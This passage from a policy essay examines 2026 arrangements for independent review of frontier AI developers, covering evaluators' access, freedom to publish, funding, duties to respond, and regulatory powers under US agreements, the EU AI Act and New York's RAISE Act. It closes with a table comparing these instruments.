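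Wright and colleagues recommend defining the law's scope by what the software does, regardless of how an employer says it uses the results, and collecting all audits in one public place. A similar rule for AI could require a published review of every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, so that anyone could see that a missing review was a violation.

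## What reviewers may see, publish and stop under the agreements and laws of 2026

In autumn 2026 outside reviewers gained better access to AI developers and more freedom to publish, but hardly any power over what a developer does with their findings. Under the terms that Anthropic and OpenAI have described, either company can release a model despite an adverse review. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September also leaves its signatories free to do this. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission take a model off the market, but it doesn't require the Commission to act on a reviewer's objection.

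Six conditions would help a reviewer change a decision. The reviewer needs to examine the model or its safety case before the decision, see enough to judge it, be free to publish the result, and be paid by someone other than the developer. The developer also needs a duty to respond, and someone needs the authority to stop a deployment or fine the company. Anthropic's agreement with METR, the best voluntary agreement, provides access, most of the freedom to publish, and independent pay.

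### Getting there before the decision

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, could solve much of the timing problem. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes how they could watch models during training and follow decisions about building and deploying them. They could then object while the company can still retrain the model cheaply. But Anthropic has not publicly promised to wait for their opinion before it trains, uses or releases a model.

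METR already tests some models before release. In September 2026 it published a summary of its predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the evaluation focused on whether the model could accelerate AI research, and METR explicitly did not assess the model's alignment. A developer can therefore truthfully say that outsiders examined a model before launch, even if they did not examine one of the main risks.

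Reviews of risk reports still come after publication. In mid-October SecureBio was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a report that Anthropic had published in August. The White House accord would not speed up such reviews, because it calls for an outside evaluator but sets no reporting requirements. A company could honour it with an audit that starts after release.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is stricter about timing. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to assessing a model's most serious risks before they put it on the EU market, normally with independent outside evaluators. They don't need outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for qualified ones and found none. Few organisations can do this work, so the second exception could matter a lot.

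### What an embedded team can see

On 15 October, Anthropic announced its agreement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports.

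Earlier reviewers had to know what to ask for. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what its team had when it assessed Anthropic's February risk report: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. That was enough to find weaknesses in the written argument. A team with access to internal systems can also find a document it didn't know existed, or learn in passing that a test went badly.

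Six people can read only a small part of what a frontier developer produces. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted by Global Security Mag, objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of examined practice. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with the volume of documents. A bigger weakness in the comparison is that bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change, and METR does not.

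Developers worry that people with this much access will carry secrets to a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that two precautions were under discussion in early October. Company employees would watch embedded teams at work, and an evaluator embedded at one laboratory could not work at another at the same time. Monitoring would discourage staff from speaking frankly. The limit on working at two laboratories would be hard on the few organisations with the necessary skills, because several developers want the same people.

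The worry has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An organisation that holds several developers' secrets will attract more capable attackers than these.

METR published proposals the day before Anthropic's announcement. It wants developers to let reviewers interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on their access. Private interviews would be the hardest of these to replace, because an employee who disagrees with a safety case may say so only when no manager is present.

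### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him in person, without giving details, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which The Indian Express reprinted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he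 denied sharing any of its intellectual property. On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, urging the company to keep working with outside researchers and warning that the dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. In its statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company also claimed to have found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and agreed with the letter's recommendations. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that OpenAI accused the researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside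 safety organisation and said their misconduct went beyond that.

Outsiders cannot settle this without the investigation's findings, which OpenAI has not published. The two sides seem to agree that contact with outside reviewers was part of the matter. They disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules, which depends on what OpenAI had authorised them to share. An employee whose job is to help an outside investigator has to discuss confidential matters, so a written list of permitted subjects would protect both the employee and the company.

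Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations in November. The dismissals may still have discouraged other employees from giving reviewers information, and an employee who decides to say nothing leaves no record of it. Unlike the federal board at Hanford, METR has no authority to investigate how OpenAI treats its staff.

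### Permission to publish

In September Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them a few days later. But two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

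The published terms depend on who the evaluator is. Anthropic is building three tiers of access:

| Tier | What the evaluator may examine | What the evaluator may publish |
|---|---|---|
| First, including SecureBio | A narrowly defined question | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More internal information | Findings without approval, subject to redactions |
| Third, METR only so far | Nearly what an employee can | Much the same as the second tier |

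In the upper two tiers, the evaluator may publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the hidden material. Reuters reports that Anthropic can demand only narrowly defined redactions from METR. UA.News lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture among the permitted categories.

Anthropic defends the approval right for new reviewers as a way to build a working relationship while they learn how its models operate. But this makes the reviewers who have had the least time to grow fond of the company the easiest to silence. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the current review. If it promotes evaluators after a favourable review and leaves critics in the first tier, readers will never see the pattern. A fixed promotion date, agreed before the review begins, would remove the suspicion that promotion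 depends on the findings.

METR's November assessment shows how much the wording of an agreement matters. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that report, METR writes, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The work had begun in August, and the terms announced in October look much narrower. Under those terms, Anthropic would have had to fit each redaction into a permitted category or leave the text in. The category "details of model architecture" may still cover a lot, however, and the public has not seen the full definition.

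A developer can also influence what a reviewer publishes without having a veto. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of the Opus 5.5 evaluation, and METR approved the final text. For its May report on four developers, METR sent a draft a week before publication and made clear that it was giving notice, not asking for approval. Both procedures let a company correct mistakes, but the second gives it less opportunity to negotiate the wording of a conclusion.

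OpenAI told Reuters that it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract with a developer it did not name, under which the evaluator could not publish confidential information without the developer's consent. Almost everything an embedded team learns is confidential at first, so such a clause could give the developer a veto over what the team publishes.

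The White House accord does not require anyone to publish an audit. The National Law Review points out that the public may have to take the companies' word for whether their systems passed.

### How much a clean audit should reassure

A favourable audit is more credible if the auditor could have detected deception by the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how far an audit could have done this. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation. At level 4, they can rule out any deception serious enough to change their conclusions.

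Level 1 matches best practice as of January 2026, and the proposal treats it as a baseline for every frontier developer. Level 2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, calls for reviewers to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's own statements and assess risk across the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and the proposal recommends research and trial audits to make them so.

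METR's embedded team appears to have much of the access that level 2 requires. Its November assessment still depended on two Anthropic researchers who collected data for it, so a company determined to mislead the team might have succeeded. Barrett and colleagues reviewed DeepMind's safety case using only published documents, so they had almost no way to detect a false statement. Both reviews could reach sound conclusions, but the second is more likely to have rested on bad information.

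An audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Under the proposal, auditors should therefore also state the conditions under which a finding holds, and the finding should lapse automatically once those conditions fail. This could influence a developer without giving anyone a veto, because a company that had told hospitals or insurers about its valid audit would no longer have one if it released a substantially different model without a new audit.

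Boards could benefit too, since the proposal would let auditors publish a redacted report and give directors the complete one. But it would not require the directors to act. Even at level 4, a company could still deploy a model after an auditor had proved its safety case wrong.

### Who pays the reviewer

Anthropic pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, directly. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic considers this a temporary arrangement for urgent work and thinks the funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity.

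Accenture also sells Anthropic's technology. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. A harsh report on Claude's safety could cost Accenture sales to its own clients, whatever it earned from the evaluation. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". They wrote that frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on what the evaluators find. Accenture seems to fail the condition about other business, but there is no public evidence that it fails the other two.

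Anthropic's own test of independence is easier to pass. The company says evaluators should not hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business, so it might meet that standard and still have good commercial reasons to be lenient. The deal is not exclusive, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. More clients would make Accenture less dependent on any one of them, but they would also be watching how it treated Anthropic.

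METR is funded by donations and does not accept compensation for its risk assessments. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments from the previous six months, so it does not obviously need a developer's money. Critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, doubt that METR is independent, because it has links to people who work at Anthropic or have invested in it. According to METR, neither AI companies nor their executives fund its work. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, it discloses in its reports any conflict it could not remove.

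Developers give METR access to models and free use of them, which it needs for research as well as evaluations. Donors could replace a lost fee but not lost access to an unreleased model, so a developer unhappy with METR has more leverage over it than METR's accounts suggest. In Gujarat, independent pay was combined with random assignment and repeat checks. The AI agreements have copied only the independent pay, and only for some reviewers. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who evaluates them.

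### What must happen after an adverse audit

Of the American agreements, the White House accord comes closest to answering this question. Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document with President Trump on 29 September. It describes four layers of control: the company's own monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The committee oversees the auditors' reports and is supposed to make sure the company addresses the problems in them.

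As The National Law Review notes, the accord does not explain what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. It sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance. A board could have a flawed safety case rewritten and consider the problem addressed, or it could delay the model until new evidence arrived. The accord does not distinguish between these responses. The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

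Anthropic's RSP includes outside review, but the reviewer has no veto and the company has no known duty to answer each objection. The agreement with METR does not appear to change this. METR's main sanction is to publish and let employees, customers, journalists or legislators pressure the company.

OpenAI already requires its training teams to reply to internal dissenting reports on their safety cases. It could easily extend this requirement to criticism from the four outside assessors it signed with in November. A team's reply might be unconvincing, but the team could no longer ignore the disagreement, the assessor could quote the reply, and the executives who hold the vetoes would have to read the exchange. The Hanford board's exchange with the energy secretary shows why the assessor should also have a right to respond to the reply.

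European law gives real power to a public authority, the EU's AI Office. Signatories of the Code of Practice send it a report on each model that poses the most serious risks, and attach outside evaluators' findings where confidentiality allows. They also promise to go ahead with a model only if they themselves judge its risks acceptable. An adverse evaluation therefore does not by itself stop a model, but the AI Office will probably see the evaluation.

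Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales, or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model, but the Commission decides whether to act on it.

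These powers mainly concern models on the EU market. They would do little about a model that an American developer used only for its own research, the setting in which OpenAI's models caused the most trouble in 2026. Officials may also hesitate to withdraw a product that millions of people use every day, for the reason Justice Douglas gave about a finished reactor.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act does not require an independent audit. If a developer commissions one anyway and the result is adverse, the state can seek a fine only if the developer has also broken one of the act's rules, for example by misdescribing its safeguards.

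None of these instruments ties money to a review, as Congress did when it froze construction funds for the laboratory in Kansas.

### The dispute over licensed private verifiers

One proposal would give an auditor's verdict legal weight without requiring the government to run the audits. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested that governments set the goals of AI regulation and require companies to buy regulatory services from licensed private regulators. Fathom, a non-profit, promotes a voluntary version in which developers that obtain a certificate from an independent verification organisation get partial protection from lawsuits. A verifier that fails to uphold the government's standards can lose its licence.

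Two California bills took up parts of the idea. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let a certified developer use its certificate as a defence in some injury lawsuits. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on their conduct.

Supporters argue that legislators lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules, while competing verifiers would have a reason to invent better tests. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, also believes that private verifiers could "insulate the facts" from the political choices. The reported stop-work order on the US government's own testers in 2026 gives his view some support. A certified developer would also lose its protection in court after an adverse audit, a penalty that the voluntary agreements lack.

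Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, replies that governments have already tried this with credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, government-certified agencies rated packages of loans, and banks still shopped among them for the top rating. The agencies kept their clients for years, and the penalties came late and were too small to threaten the agencies. Scholl sees the same weakness in accounting, where the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000.

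Scholl thinks customers would make matters worse. Some buyers of AI might prefer a lenient verifier because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people, whereas the buyer of a building wants a strict fire code because the buyer could be hurt in a fire. He also criticises Fathom for dropping the power to penalise developers that Hadfield and Clark's plan gave private regulators. Fathom's verifier could punish a client only by refusing the certificate, and would lose the client's fees by doing so.

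The threat of losing a licence deters a verifier from leniency only if the loss is likely enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verifier earns $10 million a year from a developer that will leave if the verifier is strict, and that the verifier's licence is worth $100 million. Leniency is profitable unless it brings at least a 10% chance each year of losing the licence. That chance will usually be far lower if the government learns of bad certificates only from disasters, but it could be much higher if inspectors re-examine a sample of certified models every year. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a body for this purpose, modelled on the one that oversees American financial auditors and able to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

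Another remedy is to assign verifiers at random, which stops developers from shopping for a lenient one. Scholl objects that this would also remove the competition that was supposed to improve the tests, but it seems verifiers could compete for bonuses instead of clients. In Gujarat, auditors whom the researchers had assigned at random could still earn more by being more accurate. It would be difficult, though, to measure how accurate a review of a safety case was.

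Scholl's objection is convincing against a voluntary scheme in which participants choose their own verifier. The developers with the weakest safety cases would have the most reason to stay out, much as New York employers could decide that the hiring law did not apply to them. The objection has less force against a compulsory scheme with assigned verifiers and regular checks on their work, but such a scheme would need a capable government body, which supporters of private verification had hoped to do without.

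### The instruments compared

The table covers agreements and laws adopted by November 2026. It leaves out the two California bills, Illinois's SB 315 and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act.

| Instrument | Before the decision | Access | Freedom to publish | Independent pay | Duty to answer | Power to stop or fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External review under Anthropic's RSP | Not guaranteed | Risk report, other material by agreement | Varies, sometimes with a veto for Anthropic | Yes for METR | None known | None |
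| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Possible | Close to an employee's | Yes, with narrow redactions | Yes, from donors | None known | None |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Possible | Close to an employee's in principle, details unsettled | Unsettled, approval right for new evaluators | No | None known | None |
| OpenAI's four agreements | Possible during training | Differs by organisation | OpenAI redacts confidential material | Yes for METR, unclear for others | None known | None |
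| White House accord | Not specified | Not specified | Not required | Not specified | Board committee should see that problems are addressed | None |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Usually, for signatories | Commission can demand it | Findings go to the regulator | Commission can appoint its own experts | Yes, to the Commission | Commission can do both |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | No audit required | No audit required | No audit required | No audit required | No audit required | State can seek fines for breaking the act |
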